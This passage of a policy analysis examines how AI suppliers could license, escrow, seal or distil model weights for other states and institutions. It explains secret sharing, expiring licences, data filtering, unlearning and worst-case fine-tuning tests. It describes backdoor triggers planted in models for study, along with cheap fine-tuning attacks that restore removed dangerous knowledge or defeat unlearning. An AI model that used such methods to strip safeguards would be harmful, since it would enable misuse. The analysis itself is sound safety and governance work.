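A chip licence also controls the chip rather than the model. If it expires, everything else the recipient runs on that chip stops too, while a copy of the weights on a chip that needs no licence keeps working. The supplier would therefore need to combine the licence with a sealed deployment, using attestation to ensure the weights go only to chips that enforce the licence.

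### Licences in the model file

A licence could instead be part of the model file. The simplest version is a program that checks for a valid licence before running the model, but anyone who controls the file can delete the check. Encryption protects the file only until the machine decrypts it. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that the tools OpenVINO and Windows ML can run encrypted models, but only in particular formats and with the vendors' own software.

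Researchers have also tried to build a lock into the weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model with 180 million parameters that reveals some of its knowledge only to a user with a secret key. In one experiment, the hidden knowledge was 400 invented biographies. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on half of them could not extract the other half, and having 85% of the key was almost as useless as having 5%. The result is encouraging for a small model, but the key doesn't expire, so a recipient can keep using it or pass it on.

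Cheng and colleagues try to solve this problem with OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal"), a scheme that requires a new permission for every request. A user would download the model and run it locally. Before each request, the user's software would send the owner a short code computed from the prompt, and the owner would return a token that works only for that prompt. Without the right token, the model would give poor answers. The check would have to be built so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model.

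The owner would stop issuing tokens to end access. But if the code doesn't reveal the prompt, the owner can only count requests, not tell which are harmful.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure. Someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers could learn to reproduce the model. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, how many answers would be enough:

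N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here N is the number of authorised answers, d measures how complex the model is, ε is the average squared error the copier will accept, δ is the chance that the copy turns out worse than that, and C is a constant. A copier willing to accept twice the error would need about a quarter as many answers. Nobody has good values for C and d for a frontier model, so the formula is hard to turn into a quota. But it means that the owner has to limit the total number of permissions, even for customers it trusts.

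The prototype, OML 1.0, detects unreported use but doesn't block it. Its developers fine-tuned a model of about 7 billion parameters to give secret answers to secret questions. A company that hosts the model signs a licence, pays a deposit and promises to report every use. Inspectors send the company the secret questions. If the company returns a secret answer without reporting the request, it has broken the licence and loses money from its deposit. A company that hides 5% of its requests would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of escaping 100 checks.

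The model could hold about 1,000 of these question-and-answer pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. In tests with up to about 2,000 pairs, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning. This could work for companies that sell public access to a model, but not for a ministry that runs the model on a closed network, because inspectors couldn't send it any questions.

Cheng and colleagues concede that the full version will probably take years of research. Disguising the check in complicated code would take few resources, but they offer no proof that it would stop a skilled attacker. Homomorphic encryption would give the strongest guarantee, but they consider it infeasible for a full-scale language model.

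### What each technique can withdraw

The supplier can withhold new versions under any of these schemes. They differ in what happens to a model the recipient already has.

| Technique | Can it stop use on known hardware? | Can it make every copy useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Split inference | Yes, at once | Yes, unless somebody has rebuilt the missing layers |
| Hardware locking | Not by itself, because the lock has no expiry date | No; at best it hinders copies on other chips |
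| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Yes, at once | Yes in theory, but far too slow at frontier size |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Yes, once the stored licences run out | No, because a copy can run on unlicensed chips |
| A secret key built into the model | No, if the recipient has kept the key | No, if the key has spread with the copies |
| OML with a token for each request | Yes, if anyone can build it | Yes, within the limits of the proof |
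| The OML 1.0 prototype | No; it can only detect and penalise misuse | No |

Only techniques that need the supplier for every request can stop a secret copy from working, but they leave the recipient about as dependent on the supplier as hosted access does. A recipient that moved a model onto its own premises to avoid being cut off would gain little from split inference, because the model would stop mid-sentence if the supplier disconnected.

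### When the renewal does not arrive

A licence renewal can fail to arrive because the server has broken down, a government has ordered the supplier to stop, or the recipient has unplugged the cable. The chip can't distinguish these cases. If the model kept running whenever the server was unreachable, the recipient could escape control by unplugging the cable. An effective licence therefore has to stop the model even when the cause is an accidental fault.

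Stored licences give the recipient some time. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted nineteen days, so four of Petrie's sample licences per chip would have covered it if the recipient had not restarted its chips. In his design, a chip loses the unused part of its current licence when the power goes off.

Petrie treats stockpiling licences as a form of attack, since it lets the owner keep working after a regulator has stopped approving new ones. He suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they get more. But a hospital's stockpile protects patients during a breakdown or a diplomatic dispute. The hospital might reasonably ask for ninety days' worth, but the supplier would then have to wait up to ninety days to stop someone misusing the model. Long licences make more sense for a model that can do limited harm than for one that can find serious software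 flaws.

Backup servers in several countries would protect against a breakdown, but not if the only organisation that can sign licences were ordered to stop signing them. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators' signatures to guard against a stolen key, and the number required would also affect who could cut the recipient off.

A model that ran at reduced capacity after its permission expired would be less disruptive than one that shut down completely. A hospital could keep its most urgent work going while the two sides resolved the problem. The supplier would have to accept some risk, because even a slow model can write working attack software.

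## How would model weights held in escrow work?

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the weights or their key to protect a recipient that fears losing access. An expiring licence, by contrast, protects a supplier that may want to end access. No developer has publicly reported depositing frontier weights on such escrow terms, and nobody appears to have published a detailed design. The closest guide is software escrow, which businesses have used for decades.

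### How software escrow works

A company that licenses a program usually gets a version that its computers can run but its programmers can't easily change. To repair or adapt the program, they would need the source code, which the vendor normally keeps secret. Under an escrow contract, the vendor deposits the source code with a third party, and the customer can claim it if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product.

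ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes the usual procedure. The customer tells the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the agent notifies the vendor. The agent then hands over the code unless the vendor objects, in which case the customer and vendor have to settle the dispute first.

Software escrow is common. In a survey reported in Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 62% of 174 technology and business leaders said their companies always or sometimes included escrow in software agreements. Escode, a large escrow agent, has over 9,000 customers (TDR Capital, 2026). There seems to be no public count of how often agents release a deposit.

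Escrow agents report that most deposits are faulty. Iron Mountain, then an agent, reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. Its *Escrow Verification Services FAQ* puts the incomplete share higher, at over 76% of deposits sent in for analysis. Codekeeper, another agent, finds that almost all the deposits it checks fail at first, because of missing libraries, broken build scripts or documentation that doesn't match the code (*What to know about software escrow*). These companies all sell verification, but the faults are plausible, since a vendor has little reason to perfect a package it hopes will never be used.

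Some gaps in an escrow deposit have legal causes. A word processor may include another company's spell checker, and EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* points out that the word processor's vendor may not have the spell checker's source code or the right to deposit it.

### What an AI deposit would need

Escrow agents already advertise services for AI. Escode's *What is Software Escrow* lists model weights and training settings among the things the company can hold, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* adds training data and prompt libraries. These offers show that a customer could buy escrow for an ordinary AI product, but not that any frontier developer would agree to it.

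The weights would be useless without inference code, the program that loads them, spreads them across many chips and turns text into tokens and back. A supplier may have written this code for its own chips and cloud, so a recipient with other hardware would need a different version. Other companies may also own parts of the code, as with the spell checker.

The deposit would also need to include the supplier's safeguards, including any separate classifiers. These safeguards change often. A copy of Fable 5 deposited at its release would have lacked the classifier that Anthropic added during the suspension.

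Documentation is harder to define for a model than for a program. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a guide for software customers, recommends that the deposit contain enough for "a reasonably skilled programmer" to understand, maintain and correct the software, and suggests including contact details for the people who wrote it. But nobody can correct a model by reading its weights. Maintaining a model means training it further, and building a successor takes data and methods that the supplier guards as closely as the weights. A government that ordered a cut-off might also forbid the supplier's engineers to help. A realistic deposit would therefore let the recipient keep running the model, and perhaps fine-tune it, while models elsewhere continued to improve.

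The recipient must also have suitable hardware installed before the release. Installation can take months, and a government that blocks a model may block chips too. A single server can't meet a whole country's demand, so the recipient would have to decide in advance which hospitals and ministries get access first. Until the release, it could use the chips to run open models.

For hosted software, an escrow agent can sometimes take over the vendor's existing service instead. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* has a schedule for listing the vendor's public cloud accounts and servers. A takeover could work well if an AI supplier went bankrupt, but it would fail if the supplier's government ordered both the supplier and the cloud company to stop providing the service.

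### Checking the deposit without reading the weights

The recipient needs to know that the deposited model works and is the one it has been using. To check that it is the same model, the escrow agent could use a hash, or fingerprint, of the file. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust to manage training data, has the trust send a model's hash to the cloud company that hosts the model. The company then compares this hash with that of the model the developer installs. This doesn't work if the developer uses its own hardware. In that case, an escrow agent could send the same prompts to both copies and compare the answers, though it might miss small differences.

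To test whether the model works, the agent could run it inside a protected area of a processor, as sealed systems do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested an Anthropic model with questions about biology, without the institute seeing the weights or Anthropic seeing the questions. Either side could refuse a computation, and the evaluation took under two hours. The trial shows that a tester can examine a model without getting a copy, though the organisers would have to scale up the setup for the largest models.

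Sabotage would be harder to detect in model weights than in source code. SCL advises customers to demand a warranty that the source code contains no lock or "time bomb" that would make it unusable. A programmer can at least search source code for one, but nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights and be sure that no secret phrase will make the model fail.

### Splitting the key among several custodians

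The recipient can store the encrypted weights in its own data centre while a custodian holds the key. A single custodian with the whole key could lose it, sell it or surrender it to a government. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, divides a key among several holders so that only a large enough group can reconstruct it.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 19 becomes 2. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The supplier picks a random number from 0 to 16, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

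f(x) = 5 + 3x

The custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can work back to the key:

- The first and second find the slope, 11 − 8 = 3, and then the key, 8 − 3 = 5.
- The first and third find the slope, (14 − 8) / 2 = 3, and then the key, 8 − 3 = 5.
- The second and third find the slope, 14 − 11 = 3, and then the key, 11 − 2 × 3 = 5.

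One custodian alone learns nothing about the key. The first knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8, and if the key were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. The same is true for the other two custodians.

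A real encryption key typically has 2^256 possible values, so the supplier would use a prime much larger than 17. To require three custodians instead of two, the supplier would add a random multiple of x² to the formula, because it takes three points to determine the resulting curve.

The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the key. If they add 4x to the line, it becomes 5 + 7x and the new shares are 12, 2 and 9. A thief who stole the first custodian's old share, 8, and later the second's new share, 2, would calculate a key of 14 instead of 5. This only helps if the custodians destroy their old shares.

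The number of shares required affects how many custodians it takes to release the key and how many it takes to block a release. In a two-of-three scheme, any two custodians can release the key, and any two can block its release by refusing. In a four-of-five scheme, a thief needs four shares, but any two custodians can still block a legitimate release.

Two custodians could recover the key whether they were following the contract or had taken a bribe, because the mathematics requires only that enough custodians combine their shares. Whoever combines the shares also gets the whole key, so the custodians would want to do this inside a sealed machine.

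### Who decides that a condition has occurred?

Release conditions are often the most contentious part of a software escrow negotiation, according to the National Law Review. Vendors want release only if they go bankrupt or out of business, while customers also want it if the vendor fails to provide promised support. SCL lists other conditions a customer might request, including a takeover by a competitor, the loss of key engineers, and an outside event that disrupts service for a specified time. For a frontier model, four conditions seem most relevant.

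| Condition | Who could judge it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier becomes insolvent | A bankruptcy court | Creditors may claim the weights as an asset |
| The supplier cuts off access without cause | Arbitrators chosen in advance | The two sides may disagree about the cause |
| A state breaks a treaty that promised access | A panel set up under the treaty | A ruling may take months, and the state may reject it |
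| The recipient has an emergency | A body outside the recipient's government | The recipient has an incentive to exaggerate |

Insolvency is the easiest release condition to verify, but the recipient may still have to keep paying. Under American bankruptcy law, a customer that keeps its software licence after the vendor becomes insolvent still owes licence fees. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) advises listing maintenance fees separately, so that the customer can stop paying for support it no longer gets. A hosted AI model normally has one price per token covering everything, so an escrow contract would have to separate the licence fee from the rest.

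A cut-off is easy to notice, but it is hard to judge whether it justifies releasing the weights. After the suspension of Fable 5, an arbitrator could reasonably have found that Anthropic had good cause, because it had to obey the law, and also that its foreign customers had done nothing to deserve losing the model. The contract would need to specify whether a government order counts as a release condition.

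The contract would also need a waiting period. Custodians required to release Fable 5 after fourteen days would have given it away permanently five days before normal service returned. A thirty-day wait would have prevented that but left the recipient without the model throughout the suspension. With ordinary source code, a vendor can require the customer to return the deposit once the problem is over. A recipient can also return a disk of weights, but it can't easily prove it kept no copy.

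The vendor's right to object becomes a serious weakness when the vendor's own government has caused the problem, because that government can order the vendor to object. The recipient would therefore want a deadline after which the escrow agent releases the weights unless the arbitrators forbid it. A vendor worried about misuse would want the agent to withhold the weights until the arbitrators approve their release. In a long dispute, the choice between these rules may matter more than the list of release conditions.

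### Which governments could seize or block the deposit?

If all the custodians are in the supplier's country, its government can order them not to cooperate. Under the June directive, an American custodian would probably have had to refuse a foreign recipient. If all the custodians are in the recipient's country, its government can seize their shares before a release condition is met.

Holding the weights in a neutral country avoids both problems, though either side might put pressure on that country. Microsoft announced a version of this in April 2025, when it promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to fight any such order in court and to put that commitment in its contracts with European governments.

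Microsoft's contingency plan for its EU cloud, which includes a code repository, is the closest corporate precedent for escrow against a government-ordered cut-off. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* notes that the company's president, Brad Smith, didn't specify which code the repository would hold. He also didn't say who would control it. If Microsoft did, an American court could order the company not to open it.

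Spreading the key shares among several countries would make it harder for a government to seize the key or block a release. In a three-of-five scheme with custodians in five countries, three governments would have to act together to do either. The recipient should hold the encrypted file from the start, because otherwise one government could block a release just by seizing the file.

A custodian's owner can also change. NCC Group completed the sale of Escode to funds managed by the investment firm TDR Capital in May 2026 (NCC Group, 2026). A state that had chosen Escode because of who owned it would have wanted the right to move its share to another custodian.

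### How quickly does a deposited model lose value?

A deposited model falls behind as newer ones improve on it. According to Codekeeper, when suppliers deposit software updates by hand, the stored copy is often three to six months behind the one in use. That lag may leave a word processor without a few features, but it could erase most of a frontier model's advantage. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and the best open model already ranked close behind the leaders in July. A year-old deposit may therefore be no better than a model the recipient can download for free.

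An old deposit can still be useful for continuity. A hospital that has built and tested its software around one model may be safer keeping that model than switching to a slightly better one during a crisis. A deposit's age matters much more to an intelligence agency or a cybersecurity team that needs to keep up with opponents.

The contract could require a new deposit within, say, thirty days of each model release. SCL recommends keeping the previous version as well, in case the latest one has errors. Each new deposit would need its own key shares and tests. If the supplier stopped updating the deposit during a dispute, the recipient would have to claim the old version quickly, before it lost value, so a missed update should probably be a release condition too.

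### Would escrow deter a cut-off?

Escrow might be most useful as a deterrent, with the weights never released. A supplier earns money from a frontier model partly because others can't get the weights. If it would lose that exclusivity by cutting off a recipient, it has a reason to keep the service running.

Suppose losing exclusivity would cost a supplier $10 billion, and the supplier thinks a cut-off has a 30% chance of leading to the release of the weights. The expected loss is $3 billion, so escrow would deter only cut-offs worth less than that to the supplier. If an open model of similar quality appeared and reduced the value of exclusivity to $1 billion, the expected loss would fall to $300 million.

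The best software precedent is Qt, a toolkit that programmers use to build applications. KDE, a community that develops free software, depends on it. In 1998, KDE and Qt's owner set up a foundation with the right to release Qt under a very permissive licence if the owner stopped publishing a free edition. That licence would let competitors use the code in closed products without paying. The foundation's agreements remain valid after a sale, merger or bankruptcy, and Qt has since passed through several owners. The owner and KDE each have two votes on the board, but KDE's representatives decide ties.

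KDE e.V.'s *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020) pointed to this right during a disagreement with Qt's owner. Qt is still available as free software, which fits the deterrence argument, though the owner may also benefit commercially from a free edition. The case is weaker for frontier weights. Most of Qt's code was already public, so a release would mainly have cost its owner money, while releasing frontier weights could also spread a dangerous capability. A frontier supplier would also be unlikely to give the recipient the deciding vote in a tie.

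Deterrence also works badly if the party that orders the cut-off isn't the one that loses from it. In June 2026 the US government made the decision, but Anthropic would have lost the exclusivity. A government might still hesitate because it doesn't want the weights to leave the country, but that is also a reason to forbid the deposit.

States could use escrow more directly to back their promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative ideas is for the United States to place money, computing power or other assets with a third party, and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. The paper identifies three difficulties with this idea that also help in judging an escrow of weights.

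1. If the United States gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can simply wait until then before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips abroad indefinitely while still using them remotely. Weights suit this even better, because the supplier can deposit a copy and carry on using the original.
2. The deposit has to be valuable enough to influence the decision but not so valuable that the country refuses to make it. A sum that seems large today could be trivial to a state with much more powerful AI. The falling value of old weights makes this worse.
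3. A powerful state might take its assets back by force. With weights, it would only have to destroy the copies or enough of the key shares, which makes storing them in several countries more important.

### Three objections to escrow

Releasing plain weights cannot be undone, even if the arbitrators made a mistake or the recipient's government changes a year later.

Escrow could also distort how both sides behave before any release. A recipient that wants the weights might provoke a cut-off by tolerating misuse, then claim that the supplier had no good cause. A supplier might overlook real misuse because it fears triggering a release. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows and Trustee Powers* (2007) reports a similar fear among software vendors, that customers will use the threat of release as leverage in disputes over maintenance. If the threat is strong enough to deter unfair cut-offs,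 it may also deter justified ones. The contract could reduce this danger by letting the supplier suspend individual accounts at any time and counting only the loss of the whole service as a cut-off.

Finally, a stored copy gives thieves another target. Encryption and secret sharing protect it fairly well, since a thief can't decrypt the file without enough shares of the key, but the custodians who hold those shares then become targets. RAND's highest security level assumes 1,000 attackers, while TDR Capital says Escode, a commercial escrow agent, has 275 employees. A commercial agent could hold one of several shares, but it would be a poor choice as the sole custodian of a model that could help with biological weapons.

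### Release into a sealed system or as plain weights

The custodians could release the key only to a sealed machine at the recipient's site, without giving the recipient a readable copy of the weights. The custodians, rather than the supplier, would then decide whether the machine gets its key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could use them outside an approved environment unless an oversight body provided the key. That scheme is meant to prevent unauthorised release, whereas escrow would use the key to guarantee an authorised one.

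| | Sealed release | Plain release |
|---|---|---|
| Can the recipient remove the safeguards? | Not without breaking the seal | Yes |
| Can the recipient repair or retrain the model? | Only as the approved software allows | Yes, if it has the skills and tools |
| Can the custodians end access later? | Yes, if the key expires and the seal holds | No |
| What else does the recipient depend on? | Custodians, working attestation and approved hardware | Its own hardware and staff |
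| How much exclusivity does the supplier lose? | Little, unless the recipient extracts the weights | Potentially all of it |

Sealed release makes a mistaken decision much less harmful. After the June suspension, custodians could have stopped renewing the key on 1 July and left the supplier in roughly its original position. They could therefore act after a few days instead of waiting a month. But the supplier would lose less from a cut-off, so it would have less reason to avoid one.

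The recipient would still depend on outsiders. Many sealed systems rely for protection on chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and the US government could order these American companies to stop supplying security updates or replacements. The custodians would therefore need their own copies of the certificates used to check attestations, and the recipient would need spare machines.

The custodians could use the two forms of release in sequence. After a week without service, they might provide a sealed copy with a key that expires every month, and release the plain weights only if the cut-off lasted a year. By then the plain copy would be less valuable to competitors, and the supplier would have had a year to restore access. A model that could cause mass harm might never qualify for the second step, because its dangerous knowledge would be no safer after a year. The supplier would also have to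 accept that a determined state might break the seal during that year and get the plain weights early.

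## What does a recipient gain, and keep, when it is given a distilled model?

A recipient given a distilled model gets readable weights on the first day, though for a smaller model than the supplier's own. Under an escrow agreement, it may wait years for weights that the custodians never release. It can run the distilled model on its own machines, retrain it, and keep it if relations with the supplier break down. The supplier can control only what goes into the model before the handover.

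### How a small model learns from a large one

Engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. They give both models the same text and adjust the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

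q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, q_i is its probability, and T is a number called the temperature. Suppose a model is completing "Take the tablets with" and has only three options. It gives "water" a score of 2, "food" 1 and "milk" 0.

| Temperature | water | food | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

An ordinary training text would contain only one of these words, say "water". From the teacher's probabilities, the student can also learn that "food" is a reasonable alternative and "milk" a less likely one. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains that the relative sizes of even very small probabilities hold useful knowledge. A higher temperature brings these small probabilities closer to the large ones, so they influence training more.

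The term "knowledge distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In its method, engineers compute both models' probabilities at the same high temperature and measure the mismatch:

loss = −Σ p_i log q_i

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities, q_i, match the teacher's, p_i. In the example at temperature 2, a student that gives all three words the same probability has a loss of 1.10, while a perfect copy has 1.02. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. The training text needs no human labels, so a supplier could use documents in the recipient's own language.

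A supplier that distils its own model can use all of these probabilities. An outsider who sees only the finished answers can train on the words the teacher produced, but not on the probabilities of the alternatives.

### Which abilities survive at a smaller size

A small model is much cheaper to run. A student with 5% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter teacher would have 50 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large GPU. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests for this reason that middle powers work with leading developers on distilled models.

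It is less clear how much ability the student loses. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that developers can compress trillion-parameter models with a loss of under 2%. That figure deserves little weight, because one of the techniques they cite for it, low-rank adaptation, doesn't shrink a model at all, and they say elsewhere that small models lack the full performance of large ones. On an easy test, both models may also answer nearly all the questions correctly, so a small loss there doesn't rule out a large loss on hard problems.

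A smaller model can store fewer facts, but it can still use facts included in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), models with 6.9 billion parameters did badly on a subject missing from their training data, but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A ministry could likewise attach the relevant law to each question.

Extra documents help less when the task needs a long chain of reasoning that the small model can't carry out. A distilled model should therefore remain fairly good at sorting letters, summarising reports and answering questions about a supplied text. It is likely to lose more ability in research mathematics, long programming projects and recall of obscure facts.

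Small size doesn't make a model harmless. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable 5, could reproduce the exploit that led to Fable 5's suspension. A distilled model may also become more capable after the handover. Casper and colleagues report that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. A supplier should therefore test for the abilities it fears, both before and after trying to improve them.

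### The "analog model" proposal

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, want governments to require any developer that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog model" within one to three months. It would have 0.5–5% of the frontier model's parameters, be trained on the same data and be distilled from the frontier model. Anyone could download it under a permissive licence.

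Analog models are meant mainly for safety research. In one experiment cited in the proposal, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models and found a correction in one with half a billion parameters. When they transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger. If corrections transfer well between sizes, attacks might too, and the proposal requires developers to check that an analog model wouldn't help people jailbreak the original.

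A recipient state would gain a guaranteed minimum without negotiating for it. Suppliers would pay little, though probably more than the $92,759 that Upadhyay and colleagues estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters. That estimate includes $70,053 for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so if each GPU managed 400 trillion operations a second, 5,700 hours would cover about 170 billion tokens. The largest known datasets hold more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as many, and training on all of them would cost about $6 million. A frontier developer could still afford this, since the original model costs hundreds of millions.

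### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out biology that could be relevant to weapons for some models and leaving it in for another.

Their filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms. This check needed very little computing, and about 92% of documents passed it. A small classifier then removed the flagged documents that it labeled as risky. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8–9% of the total.

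The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the biology that had been filtered out, they did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, while earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. A recipient could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally making it dangerous.

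These results are limited because the questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The models were also far from the frontier, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the multiple-choice questions.

A filtered model can also use dangerous text that a user gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can find such text could also read it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for specialist information better than novices, so a model that knows a subject may be better at finding dangerous text than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

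Ten thousand training steps also cost less than one might expect. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $400 at $12 per GPU-hour. Casper and colleagues say that even an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training data. Nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is, though it may be a small one for a state with its own biologists.

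Filtering also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A filtered model might be useless to a public health laboratory that wanted help with influenza.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, because defenders need to know about the same software flaws as attackers.

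### Making a model forget before distilling it

A supplier that wants to share a smaller version of an existing model already has a teacher model, which may contain dangerous knowledge. The supplier can try to suppress that knowledge through further training, called unlearning. But a few steps of fine-tuning usually restore it, because much of it remains in the weights.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can make the removal of a capability last longer. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and had a new model with random weights imitate it. When they retrained both models on Korean, the original recovered the language quickly, while the new one learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The same approach worked for arithmetic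 when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

A further experiment, in which the researchers trained the original bilingual model to imitate one that had never seen Korean, helps to explain why. The bilingual model's outputs came to match the other model's almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. The slower relearning therefore depended on starting with new weights rather than on matching outputs alone.

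Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them through distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

The value of α sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. Suppose the old weight is 0.8, the random number is 0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. A larger α made the removal last longer but generally required more training to repair the model. At the method's strongest setting, the removal was as durable as with retraining on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much computing as that retraining.

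The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made weapons-related knowledge harder to restore, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

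For a supplier that plans to distil a model anyway, unlearning first adds little cost. But in the Korean and arithmetic experiments the student had the same design and size as the teacher, so the results don't show what happens when a model with a trillion parameters is distilled into one with 50 billion.

A supplier should not rely on unlearning alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) cites research that defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. It also describes a newer approach, in which developers confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during its initial training, then leave those parts out of the release. A supplier might use this to give a medical institute a part that it withholds from everyone else. Researchers have demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

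### Testing the worst a recipient could do

A supplier can also try to make its own model dangerous before it hands over the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open model gpt-oss. The researchers trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, and they trained another to solve hacking exercises.

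Both versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model.

This kind of test is useful because it includes what a recipient could add to the model, including information from the web. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a supplier can infer little about a much stronger model from a finding about one from August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release.

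The gpt-oss study also complicates the case for filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace's team found that gpt-oss's filtering was ineffective. This result may differ from O'Brien's because the filters worked differently, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used for filtering.

When the recipient is a state, the supplier should assume a capable attacker in these tests. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing rival the developer's own. Some states belong in the last group, so a test that gives the attacker one GPU for an afternoon would not show what they could do.

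### Public release or download by vetted recipients

A supplier can publish a distilled model for everyone or send it only to recipients it has checked. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) favour keeping most models open but limiting downloads of some frontier models to researchers with suitable credentials. They compare this with UK Biobank, a store of medical data that researchers have to apply to use. They suggest closed test environments for people who need to experiment without holding the weights.

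| | Public release | Download by vetted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a copy? | Anyone | Institutions that the supplier has approved |
| What can the supplier require? | Compliance with a licence it can rarely enforce | Identity checks, security standards and reports of any leak, as well as a licence |
| Who can look for flaws? | Anyone with the skills and hardware | Approved recipients, and any auditors they may admit |
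| What happens after a leak? | Nothing changes | The model may become available to everyone |

A licence alone is weak protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open models, although Meta's terms prohibited it. A supplier would have more influence over a named ministry because it could end other cooperation if the ministry passed on the weights. But it would first have to find out which ministry was responsible.

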